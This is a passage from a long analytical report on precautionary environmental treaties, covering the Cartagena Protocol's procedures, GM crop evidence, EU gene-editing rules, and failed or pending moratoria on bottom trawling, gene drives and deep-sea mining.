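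Delegates from more than 130 governments met in Montreal on 24 January 2000. Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who chaired the conference, postponed the question of trade law until the delegates had made progress on grain. The Like-Minded Group unexpectedly demanded again that the treaty cover everything, which some observers took for a bargaining move. On the second-to-last day the Miami Group said it wanted to reopen articles that everyone had agreed on, and the other groups refused. Mayr and the leading delegates settled the text in the early hours of 29 January.

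### A shipment of modified seed

The core of the treaty is *advance informed agreement*, a procedure that applies before the first shipment of a living modified organism (LMO) intended for release into the environment. The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) reproduces the rules. Suppose a company wants to sell Bt maize seed to farmers in another country, both countries are parties, and the company's notification arrives on 1 March.

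1. *Notification.* The company describes the maize, its new trait and its intended use to the importing country's national authority. The exporting country must make the company legally responsible for the accuracy of this information.
2. *Acknowledgement.* The authority has 90 days, until 30 May, to reply. It states whether it will follow its own law or the Protocol's procedure, and whether the company must wait for written consent. It can choose to let the seed in if the company hears nothing for at least another 90 days.
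3. *Risk assessment.* If written consent is necessary, the authority must make sure that someone assesses the risks. It can require the company to do the work and pay for it.
4. *Decision.* By 26 November, 270 days after the notification, the authority approves the import, prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. If it asks for more data and the company takes 60 days to supply them, the deadline moves to 25 January. The authority must give reasons for anything other than unconditional consent.
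5. *Transport.* The shipping papers identify the seed as an LMO and name its relevant traits.
6. *Review.* The authority can change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information. The company can ask for a review if the circumstances or the evidence have changed, and the authority must answer within 90 days.

The authority's silence does not count as consent at step 2 or step 4, so an understaffed ministry can keep the seed out indefinitely by never answering. The deadlines mainly help a company dealing with an authority able to meet them.

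The Protocol does not cover medicines for people if another international agreement or organisation deals with them. Living modified organisms in transit, or on their way to a laboratory or similar facility, do not have to go through the consent procedure.

### Fifty thousand tonnes of the same maize

If the same maize is shipped as 50,000 tonnes of animal feed, the Protocol does not require the company to notify the importing country or wait for its consent. The government that approved the maize for use at home must report the approval to the online Biosafety Clearing-House within 15 days. Other governments then have to notice the report and decide whether their own law restricts the maize. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will decide on the first import within 270 days, after a risk assessment.

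Exporters only have to state in the shipping papers that the cargo "may contain" LMOs and is not for planting. The Miami Group had argued that anything stricter would force exporters to rebuild their storage and transport systems to keep GM and ordinary grain apart. In 2006 the parties agreed that exporters who know that a cargo contains LMOs must say so, while others can still write "may contain".

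The exporter has to act first when a shipment is seed, but the importing government has to act first when it is grain. Most of the trade was in grain, so the Miami Group kept most of its exports out of the consent procedure.

The distinction between seed and feed depends on what the buyer does with the grain, because feed maize can germinate. In 2001 Ignacio Chapela and David Quist reported in *Nature* that they had found modified DNA in local maize in Oaxaca, although Mexico had stopped allowing farmers to plant GM maize three years earlier. Other scientists criticised their methods, and the journal later said the evidence had not justified publication. But in 2004 a North American environmental commission concluded that modified genes had entered local maize, probably from American grain that farmers had planted.

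### What the precaution clauses allow

Under Article 10.6, which covers seed, "lack of scientific certainty due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge" about the extent of possible harm does not prevent a country from taking a decision "as appropriate" to avoid or minimise that harm. Article 11.8 repeats this rule almost word for word for grain.

These clauses give a government more freedom than Principle 15, because they do not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measure to be cost-effective. In Randall's terms, they let each government set the thresholds for the threat and the remedy. But they do not require anyone to act, unlike the London Protocol's precautionary article.

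The term "precautionary approach" appears in the treaty's preamble and Article 1, although Falkner writes that the treaty contains neither that term nor "precautionary principle". Neither term appears in the two clauses.

Article 15 somewhat limits a government's freedom to refuse imports by requiring risk assessments to be "scientifically sound". An annex adds that a lack of scientific consensus does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. Suppose an assessor finds wild relatives of a crop growing near the fields, but nobody has measured how often the two cross. The assessor cannot report that the crop is dangerous or that it is safe. Article 10.6 allows the government to refuse the seed because of that gap, as long as it explains its reasons.

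The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health also permits provisional precautionary measures when the evidence is insufficient. A government that adopts them must look for better evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time. The Cartagena Protocol imposes no such duty, so a refusal can last until the exporter presents new information.

### Livelihoods, trade law and what each side could claim

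Article 26 lets governments take socio-economic considerations into account, which Falkner counts as a concession to developing countries. However, these considerations must arise from the effect of living modified organisms on biological diversity, and any decision must be consistent with the country's other international obligations. A government could probably rely on Article 26 if modified maize threatened local varieties that a village depends on. It would have a much weaker case if it only wanted to protect its farmers from cheaper imports.

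The negotiators never settled how the Protocol relates to trade law. They took a disputed clause out of the main text and wrote three statements into the preamble:

- Trade and environment agreements should support each other.
- The Protocol does not change rights and obligations under existing agreements.
- The previous statement is not intended to subordinate the Protocol to other agreements.

In a dispute, an exporter could quote the second and an importer the third. This provided no useful legal guidance, but it helped a great deal in getting countries to sign.

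The European Commission (2000) said the Community had achieved all its main objectives. Falkner thinks the treaty added little to European rules but made them more legitimate abroad. Exporters kept grain out of the consent procedure, and companies hoped common rules would make the trade respectable. Developing countries won the right to refuse LMOs and to charge the exporter for the assessment, but they gained no control over products made from LMOs. Environmental groups celebrated the precaution clauses. Falkner thinks agreement was possible only because the parties postponed the hardest questions, including liability for damage. They adopted a supplementary protocol on liability in 2010, which took effect in 2018.

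### Exporters outside, and the WTO panel

The Protocol took effect in September 2003 and has more than 170 parties. Uruguay is the only one of the six Miami Group countries to have joined. Brazil, now one of the largest exporters of GM crops, is also a party.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol. Its absence matters less than the absence of a large CFC producer would have mattered to the ozone regime, because each importing country can apply its own rules to whatever arrives. Article 24 requires trade with non-parties to be consistent with the Protocol's objective. But the United States has no duty under the Protocol to notify anyone or to vouch for an exporter's information, and it can challenge an import refusal at the WTO.

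In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina brought WTO complaints against the EU over its restrictions on GM crops. The EU had approved almost no new GM crops since 1998, and six member states had banned crops that it had already approved. In the case, known as *EC–Biotech*, the EU asked the WTO panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account.

In its 2006 report, the panel declined to take the Protocol into account. International law requires a treaty's interpreters to consider other rules that apply "in the relations between the parties", and the panel read "the parties" as all WTO members. Many of them had not joined the Protocol, including the three that had complained. The panel also declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of international law.

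Critics pointed out that on this reading almost no environmental treaty could count, because almost none binds every WTO member. Their objection to the reasoning is fair, but a narrower test that considered only the countries in the dispute would have given the same result.

The panel found that the EU had caused undue delay by effectively suspending approvals between 1999 and 2003. It also found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. Because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the same crops, the member states could not claim that the evidence was insufficient. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe, or whether the EU may require approval before sale. A government would have a stronger defence than the EU had if it refused a crop after a competent assessment found real gaps in the evidence.

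### What later studies found

The broadest later review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), for which a committee of the US National Academies examined more than 900 studies. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale posed greater risks to human health than conventional ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, but noted that long-term environmental changes are hard to assess. Modified genes had spread to wild plants without any demonstrated ecological harm. The committee favored regulating crops based on the characteristics of the product rather than the process used to make it.

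Its conclusions rest mostly on herbicide-tolerant and Bt varieties of maize, soybean and cotton. Regulators assessed these crops before companies could sell them, so the crops' record cannot show whether the assessments were unnecessary or effective. The record also cannot show that modified fish or *gene drives*, inserted genes designed to spread through a wild population, would be safe. Campaigners have sought a moratorium on gene drives.

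Field studies published in 2001 found that monarch caterpillars met too little pollen from most Bt maize for it to do them much harm. One early variety had far more toxic pollen, but farmers grew little of it and it soon left the market. Other researchers later argued that monarchs were declining because farmers who grew herbicide-tolerant crops had killed the milkweed by spraying. The National Academies committee found that scientists did not agree on this. The alarm raised by the 1999 experiment may therefore have been reasonable but focused on the wrong trait, the Bt toxin rather than herbicide tolerance.

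British researchers directly tested the effect of spraying. For each crop, they split about 60 fields in half, planted one half with a herbicide-tolerant variety and the other with a conventional one, and counted weeds and insects. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies in the tolerant beet and spring oilseed rape, but more weeds in the tolerant maize. The herbicide regime caused these differences, so a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant variety could have had the same effect.

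Resistance has been the clearest problem on farms. Weeds that survive glyphosate, the main herbicide used with these crops, spread through American fields after 2000 because farmers relied on the herbicide year after year. Insects have also become resistant to the Bt toxins in some crops. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues (2023) examined 73 cases, each covering one pest's response to one toxin in one country. The number of cases in which resistance had made the crop less effective rose from three in 2005 to 26 in 2020. In 30 cases, the pests had not become less susceptible. Ordinary pesticides also lead to resistance, so these findings support regulating how farmers use the crops more than they support refusing to import them.

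None of this settles what a country like Mexico should do. Evidence from American fields, where farmers mostly buy new seed, applies poorly to villages where people save and exchange seed. Even perfect data on gene flow would not show whether a local variety with one foreign gene has lost something worth protecting.

### Zambia and the costs of refusal

In 2002, during a food crisis in southern Africa, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Nearly three million Zambians needed aid. The government cited risks to health, local maize and exports to Europe, and maintained its refusal after sending a team of scientists abroad to investigate.

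Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted genetically modified maize if it was milled first, so that nobody could plant it. Zambia refused even milled maize. Milling removes the risk of gene flow, so the remaining reasons to refuse were health concerns and the fear of losing customers. The health argument was already weak because Americans had been eating genetically modified maize for years, although Zambians ate far more maize than Americans did.

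The World Food Programme had to remove maize already in the country and find replacements. Critics have said that people starved because of Zambia's refusal. That is plausible for some districts, but other food arrived and I know of no reliable count of deaths. The Protocol did not cause the refusal, since it was not yet in force and Zambia joined only in 2004, but it would not have prevented the refusal either.

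Bt eggplant is better evidence of the harm delay can do, because India suspended its release in 2010 while neighbouring Bangladesh approved it in 2013. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with about 1,200 Bangladeshi farmers. Those who grew the Bt variety had net yields more than 40% higher and spent less on pesticides. Indian farmers probably missed out on similar gains, though one trial cannot show how long the gains would last.

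Larger estimates need more caution. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay in approving golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready, but its developers held the first field trial only in 2004 and were still improving its vitamin content and yield years later.

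### The Protocol's meetings to October 2026

The parties still struggle with basic administration. The Convention on Biological Diversity's record of their tenth meeting, which ended in 2022, includes a reminder that every government must name an authority to handle notifications. Exporters need that authority in order to request consent.

Governments also disagree about whether to keep monitoring new developments in synthetic biology. Third World Network, a group that campaigns for strict rules, reports that in May 2024 some governments opposed further monitoring and preferred to discuss training and technology transfer. It says most of them were from countries that grow and export LMOs. Scientific advisers discussed the risk assessment of LMOs again in October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *SBSTTA 27 Highlights* (2025).

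The Convention on Biological Diversity scheduled the Protocol's twelfth meeting for 19 to 30 October 2026 in Yerevan, Armenia. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) reports that the parties adopted eight decisions under the Protocol on 23 October. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists risk assessment of living modified organisms and synthetic biology among the subjects of the wider conference's decisions. The next conference is due in Ecuador in 2028.

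### Europe relaxes its rules for gene editing

The EU has moved some way towards judging the plant itself rather than how it was made. Newer techniques such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the GMO rules. Older varieties made by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals remained exempt, although those methods alter DNA at random.

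On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to change this, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1388 took effect on 16 July and that most of it will apply from 17 July 2028. It divides plants from *new genomic techniques* (NGTs) into two categories:

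- *NGT-1* plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, they treat the plants much like conventional ones.
- *NGT-2* plants have more extensive changes and still need a GMO-style risk assessment and authorisation. Member states can ban their cultivation.

The EU will still regulate some plants by the process used to make them, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) says it will now regulate plants by their final characteristics instead. Plants that tolerate herbicides or contain insecticidal substances cannot qualify as NGT-1, which makes some sense given the resistant weeds and insects. But breeders have used chemical mutation to make herbicide-tolerant sunflowers, and these need no GMO authorisation. If a breeder made the same change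 by gene editing, the sunflower would be NGT-2.

Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) supports the change but argues that regulators should treat all engineered crops, including those with genes from other species, like conventional ones. It cites a scientific consensus, which is reasonable for the crops that the National Academies reviewed but less so for traits that nobody has grown widely. Opponents now talk less about ecological harm. IFOAM, which represents organic farmers, told Food Ingredients First that its main remaining worry was patents and corporate control of seed. The rules bar organic farmers from using NGT plants and require an NGT-1 label on seed bags, but critics complain that food will not carry one.

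The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the reform as a way to get hardier crops that need fewer pesticides. The reform applies only to plants, and Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, criticise the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

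The regulation does not bind countries outside the EU. Governments disagree about whether a small edit creates the "novel combination of genetic material" that makes a plant an LMO. A European company could therefore sell an NGT-1 seed at home much like a conventional one but still need advance informed agreement to export it.

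## Proposed moratoria that states refused or left unresolved

Studying the six agreements alone cannot show why states accepted limits before scientists agreed. For example, campaigners pressed for several of the agreements. If they pressed just as hard for limits that states refused, their pressure may still be necessary, but it is not enough, and something else decided the outcome.

Three refused or unresolved proposals are similar enough to the six agreements for a useful comparison. They concern high-seas bottom trawling, gene drives and deep-sea mining. The proposed bottom-trawling moratorium is the closest match to the driftnet resolutions, because its supporters asked the same body for the same kind of remedy. All three proposals reached formal negotiations, so they provide no evidence about proposals that no government took up. The 2013 geoengineering amendment could count as either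 a success or a failure, because governments adopted it but too few have accepted it for it to take effect.

### Bottom trawling at the General Assembly

Bottom trawlers drag heavy nets across the seabed. On the high seas, they often work around seamounts, where cold-water corals can be centuries old. HeraldNet's *Iceland, Russia block U.N. ban on bottom trawling* cites a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report that found the nets can wipe out whole habitats. Few people disputed that trawling could do this damage, but scientists had surveyed only a small part of the deep sea and did not know how much coral there was or how much the trawlers had already destroyed.

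According to a United Nations summary of a General Assembly debate in December 2006, IUCN, an international conservation union, said that bottom trawling caused about 95% of the damage to deep-water systems, citing a report by the UN Secretary-General. This percentage does not measure how large the total damage was.

More than 1,100 marine scientists called for a moratorium on bottom trawling in early 2004, and IUCN's members asked for an interim prohibition the same year. The UN General Assembly did not agree to one, but it asked governments to consider bans case by case and promised to review progress in 2006. At UN talks in June 2005, Spain blocked the moratorium with support from Portugal and eventually France. A campaigner quoted in FishSec's *UNICPOLOS fails to recommend a moratorium on bottom trawling* (2005) said Spain was protecting 19 vessels that fished off Patagonia. Iceland also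 objected, preferring regional measures.

The final UN negotiations ended early on 23 November 2006 without a ban on bottom trawling. Reuters' *UN drive for ban on ocean bottom trawling fails* (2006) reported strong opposition from a handful of fishing nations led by Iceland, and HeraldNet also blamed Russia. According to FishSec's *Iceland blocks protection for deep sea biodiversity* (2006), Iceland alone then blocked a compromise that would have protected vulnerable areas immediately.

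Iceland could do this only because the other governments wanted consensus. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, and critics quoted by Inter Press Service blamed both Iceland and the other governments, which were unwilling to oppose it. The supporters' caution is understandable, though, because the resolution was non-binding, and outvoting the states that owned the trawlers would have achieved little unless someone was prepared to put pressure on them afterwards.

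The UN General Assembly instead told regional fisheries bodies, in Resolution 61/105 (*Sustainable fisheries*, 2006), to assess whether bottom fishing would significantly harm vulnerable ecosystems. By the end of 2008 they were to close areas where such ecosystems were likely to occur, unless they had measures in place to prevent the harm. Where no regional body existed, each state was to do the same for its own vessels or stop authorising them. Spain's fisheries ministry, MAPA, was pleased with the resolution and linked it to a proposal Spain had made in 2005 (*U.N. Assembly says no to ban on bottom trawling*, 2006). New Zealand had wanted more but still called the result a major step forward (TerraNature, *NZ government calls compromise UN draft resolution "progress"*).

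Campaigners thought the resolution was full of loopholes. The worst was probably that each state would assess the damage done by its own fleet. In 2009 the Assembly partly addressed this by calling on states not to allow bottom fishing until the assessments had been carried out. On paper, this put the burden of proof on the fishing nations, as the driftnet resolutions had done, but without first stopping the fishing everywhere.

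Trade pressure seems to be one reason driftnets and trawls fared differently. Japan was under American trade pressure in 1991, but the opponents in 2006 included several large fishing nations, and no major importer appears to have threatened them similarly. Bottom trawling was also common in coastal waters worldwide, which gave many governments a reason to worry about the precedent. The size of the industry does not explain the difference. Mail & Guardian's *Trawling moratorium ends up dead in the water* (2006) quotes environmentalists who put the high-seas trawling fleet at a few hundred vessels, while about 850 had set driftnets in the North Pacific. The evidence of harm from trawling was no weaker either.

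### Gene drives under the biodiversity convention

A parent passes an ordinary gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

Scientists could use a gene drive to alter a wild species or eliminate it locally. The most discussed use is against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of one such species within 7 to 11 generations. But nobody had released an engineered gene drive in the wild, so nobody knew how far one would spread there or what would happen to other species.

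Ordinary field trials are a poor way to test an organism designed to spread, because it may not stay inside the trial. If a trial goes wrong, it might be impossible to reverse, but without trials, a moratorium that lasts until the evidence is complete might never end. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing such organisms but favoured more laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials.

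In 2016, campaign groups asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on gene drives. In their *Synthetic biology* decision that year, the parties only noted that their earlier call for precaution with synthetic biology could also apply to some organisms containing gene drives. The campaigners tried again at Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2018.

Countries that favoured biotechnology and dozens of scientists opposed the moratorium, according to a *Nature* report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. African governments were also prominent opponents. More than nine in ten malaria deaths occur in Africa, so a moratorium could have delayed a treatment for one of their worst public health problems. The convention's 196 parties (by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count) decide by consensus, and the *Nature* report concluded that the proposal had never been likely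 to succeed.

The 2018 decision, also titled *Synthetic biology*, acknowledges both potential benefits and potential harms. It calls on governments to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only under three conditions:

- Someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate.
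- Where appropriate, the government has "sought or obtained" the consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

The words "sought or" make the third condition much weaker, since a government could arguably meet it by asking a village and going ahead after the village refused.

Both sides claimed to be satisfied with the UN Biodiversity Convention's decision on gene drives. *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* (Saez, 2018) reports that groups that had wanted a moratorium praised it. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) describes the same meeting as rejecting "a moratorium-like decision". Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* gives the campaigners some credit, because nobody had expected a full moratorium and the conditions apply even to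 experimental releases. Since a careful regulator would do roughly what the decision says anyway, its effect depends on the regulator.

Later decisions have kept to the case-by-case approach. Experts working under the Cartagena Protocol wrote voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives, which the protocol's parties welcomed in 2024. In 2025 campaigners took their proposal to IUCN's congress in Abu Dhabi. One version of the motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), asked members to consider only products that did not involve modified wild organisms, including gene-drive organisms, that could reproduce in nature. The motion narrowly failed, and members adopted a policy of judging each project separately. IUCN resolutions do not bind governments.

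Individual governments can still stop a project. In August 2025 Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research group that hoped eventually to use gene drives. Days earlier, the group had released genetically modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive.

### Deep-sea mining, still undecided in late 2026

Mining companies want to collect polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Many lie on the Pacific floor in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes seabed minerals outside national waters the common heritage of humankind and gives the International Seabed Authority (ISA) control over mining them. The ISA has issued rules for exploration but not for commercial mining.

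Tests of mining machines have shown that mining does local damage. In 2025 Daniel Jones and colleagues reported that tracks from a 1979 test in the zone were still visible 44 years later, although some animals had begun to return. Another team found 37% fewer small seabed animals and 32% fewer species in the vehicle's tracks after a 2022 trial by The Metals Company, the Canadian firm closest to commercial mining. Outside the tracks, where only the sediment cloud had settled, the number of animals had not clearly fallen, but the mix of species had changed.

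At the ISA's meetings in July 2026, a network of deep-sea scientists said it remains uncertain how far the effects of mining spread, how they add up, whether ecosystems recover, and whether the proposed ways of reducing the damage work. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) also records IUCN's statement that mining threatens 62% of the mollusc species it had assessed that live only at hydrothermal vents. That figure has little bearing on nodule mining, because nodules lie on muddy plains far from the vents.

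By the end of the July session, 46 countries, just over a quarter of the ISA's members, supported a moratorium or "precautionary pause". Malawi, Madagascar, Romania, Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo had recently joined them. UA.News' *US court rules seabed lease plan unlawful*, relaying a BBC report, says that more than 2,000 scientists had also called for a suspension, though the article's count of more than 30 supporting countries is out of date.

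Some of the opposition is economic. A report that campaigners cited at the session estimated that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax revenue from mines on land.

China, Japan and India wanted the ISA to finish the mining rules first and resisted a broader review of how it works. Naoero, the Pacific state formerly called Nauru, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company and argued that a moratorium has no basis in the convention. In 2021 it invoked a clause that gave the ISA two years to complete the rules. The ISA missed that deadline, and its Council will return to the text in March 2027.

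The ISA's decision rules hinder both supporters and opponents of mining. The Council needs consensus to adopt mining rules, so a few members can block them. But once the ISA's technical commission recommends approving a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in each of its groups of states, votes to reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan counts as approved, whereas a deadlock under the London Protocol's reverse list keeps the prohibition in place.

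Vanuatu asked the ISA's Assembly in July to consider how members could judge whether the science is adequate. Delegates distinguished "sufficient scientific evidence" from the "best available science", which always exists but may be insufficient. They did not reach consensus, and Vanuatu will continue the discussions. Without an agreed test, supporters of a pause until the evidence is sufficient cannot say when it would end.

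### The American licences

The United States never joined the convention and says that the ISA's rules do not bind it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. NOAA, the agency responsible for those waters, issued a rule on 21 January 2026 that lets a company apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The company's other subsidiaries hold ISA contracts for part of that area.

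NOAA is due to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify The Metals Company's application for a seabed mining permit (PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026)). This is a smaller step than the permit decision suggested by headlines such as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA would then have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take public comments before deciding on a permit (Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). The company expects the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027. NOAA had already certified an application from the company for exploration, and two conservation groups sued over it on 30 September (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea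 Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

The US government has also begun leasing the seabed in its own waters, which no ISA moratorium would cover. On 19 November it sold exploration rights to 31.5 million acres off American Samoa for $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Three days earlier, a federal judge had invalidated the review of the sale's effects on endangered species because it considered only the leases, not the mining that might follow (Common Dreams, *Defying Judge and Risking 'Irreversible' Biodiversity Loss*). She later ruled the same way on a sale planned near the Northern Mariana Islands.

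ISA members disagree about how to respond. Many said in July that any mining outside the ISA would be unlawful, but they could not agree to ask an international tribunal for its opinion. The Council extended the exploration contract of the company's Naoero subsidiary. Greenpeace warned that imposing no consequences would look like permission. Another observer group argued that the ISA had brought the challenge on itself by taking so long over its rules. Both points seem fair. The unfinished rules have so far kept ISA contractors from mining commercially, but they have also given an impatient company a reason to try mining outside the ISA.

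### How these cases differ from the six agreements

How much scientists knew does not distinguish the proposals that states refused from those they agreed to. Researchers knew at least as much about the damage from trawls in 2006 as they had about driftnets in 1991. They have also measured more harm from test mining than anyone had measured from drums of radioactive waste by 1993. Campaigners and sympathetic governments were active on all three proposals that failed or remain unresolved, and many scientists publicly supported two of them.

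The clearest difference from the agreements that succeeded is that states holding out against those agreements came under outside pressure. Japan faced the prospect of American sanctions over driftnets, and countries outside the Montreal Protocol stood to lose export markets. Britain could not dump radioactive waste because seamen would not sail the ships. Iceland faced nothing comparable in 2006, and neither did the opponents of a gene-drive moratorium. The United States, which used its market to end driftnetting, is now the main state promoting deep-sea mining. Other countries could still make mining costly by refusing to handle the metal or by acting against companies within their reach, and Legal 500 warns companies that they face legal risks under other countries' laws.

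Consensus rules made refusal easier but do not fully explain it, because governments also adopted the driftnet moratorium and the Cartagena Protocol by consensus. Consensus rules seem to matter most when nobody can put pressure on the last few objectors. The parties to the London Convention did not need unanimous support to suspend radioactive dumping in 1983, which they did by a vote of 19 to 6.

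Most states that voted to end radioactive dumping gave up nothing, but African governments that opposed the gene-drive moratorium hoped gene drives would protect their own people from malaria. They could not be sure that existing methods would be enough.

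## What took the place of scientific consensus

Outside pressure helps explain why states accepted some limits and refused others, but nobody threatened anyone over the London Protocol. Other conditions must have mattered too, and eight seem worth testing.

The table rates each case on all eight. The ratings are judgements, and several are borderline. The ratings for the three proposals at the bottom describe what supporters asked for.

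| Case | Few bear the cost | Substitute | No veto | Trade or market leverage | Earlier national or regional action | Event and campaign | Detectable breaches | Revisable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Radioactive dumping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Driftnets | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
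| London Protocol | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| OSPAR ban | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cartagena Protocol | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Bottom trawling | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gene drives | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Deep-sea mining | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

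Market leverage and earlier action distinguish fairly well between the agreements and the proposals that failed. The ability to detect breaches was, if anything, more common among the failed proposals.

### Who pays, and what they can use instead

A government needs very little evidence to vote for a restriction when it gives up nothing by doing so. If a measure restricts only a few states or companies, a majority can form while the facts are still in dispute. The ban on dumping radioactive waste is the best example, since most of the states that voted for it had never dumped any.

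But the high-seas trawling fleet was small too, and only a handful of companies want to mine the deep sea. When a cost falls on a few, each has more reason to fight because each has a lot to lose. Having few losers therefore seems to help only if they can't block the decision, or if someone can make blocking it expensive.

A cheap substitute makes being right about the danger less important, because a government loses little if it restricts something harmless. The London Protocol is the clearest example, since industry was already disposing of most of its waste on land by the time governments signed.

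*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) argues that the treaty came before competitively priced substitutes for CFCs, although people usually cite it as if the substitutes came first. Negotiators in 1987 only expected a substitute, and the treaty then created much of the market for it. Companies including AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses in 1988, but many replacements sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs. The United States narrowed that gap by taxing CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound for the standard type and reaching $5.35 by 1995.

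States agreed to the Cartagena Protocol even though there was no cheap substitute for the genetically modified crops it covers. Exporting countries accepted it only after grain was removed from the consent procedure, so weaker terms secured their agreement, as a substitute might have done. Deep-sea mining also fits poorly with the theory that cheap substitutes make agreement possible, because mines on land already produce the same metals and states still haven't agreed to a pause.

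### Costs and benefits when the benefits are unknown

Both conditions belong to a more general theory, in which governments support environmental treaties when it is in their interest. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) predicted a government's position from how vulnerable the country's environment is to the problem and from the country's *abatement costs*, meaning what it would have to spend on the solution. They compared these costs across countries as a share of national income.

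| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement costs | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement costs | Dragger | Intermediate |

States that are pushers demand strict rules and draggers resist them, while the other two types of state fall in between. Spain was a natural pusher on radioactive waste because Europe's main dump site was off its coast and it had no dumping programme to give up.

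Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) later judged in *National Self-interest* that their predictions had largely held for ozone. But West Germany, which they had predicted would be a dragger, and the United States, which they had predicted would be an intermediate, both supported large cuts by the end. For acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected. They also report that Ian Rowlands applied the scheme to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. He had sorted the countries into three types, so random guessing would have got about eight right.

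The larger problem with using vulnerability to explain precautionary agreements is that scientists often disagree about how vulnerable a country is. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments act on the vulnerability they perceive. West Germany, for example, changed its acid rain policy in the early 1980s when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. Relying on perceived vulnerability makes the theory more realistic, but it also makes it depend on science again, because people mostly learn about such damage from scientists.

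The doctoral thesis *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment* (Dietz, 2015) treats the costs and benefits of an agreement as each high, low or uncertain. A government that expects low costs but can't estimate the benefits should lean towards an agreement, because at worst both the costs and the benefits are low. If it expects low benefits and can't estimate the costs, it should resist. If it can't estimate either, it should fund more research.

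In his thesis, Dietz compared two successful negotiations, on ozone and on long-lived pollutants such as DDT, with two failures, on Arctic haze and forests. He found that states tolerated uncertainty better when it affected only the benefits and they expected the costs to be low. The thesis isn't a fully independent test of Sprinz's theory, because Sprinz co-supervised it.

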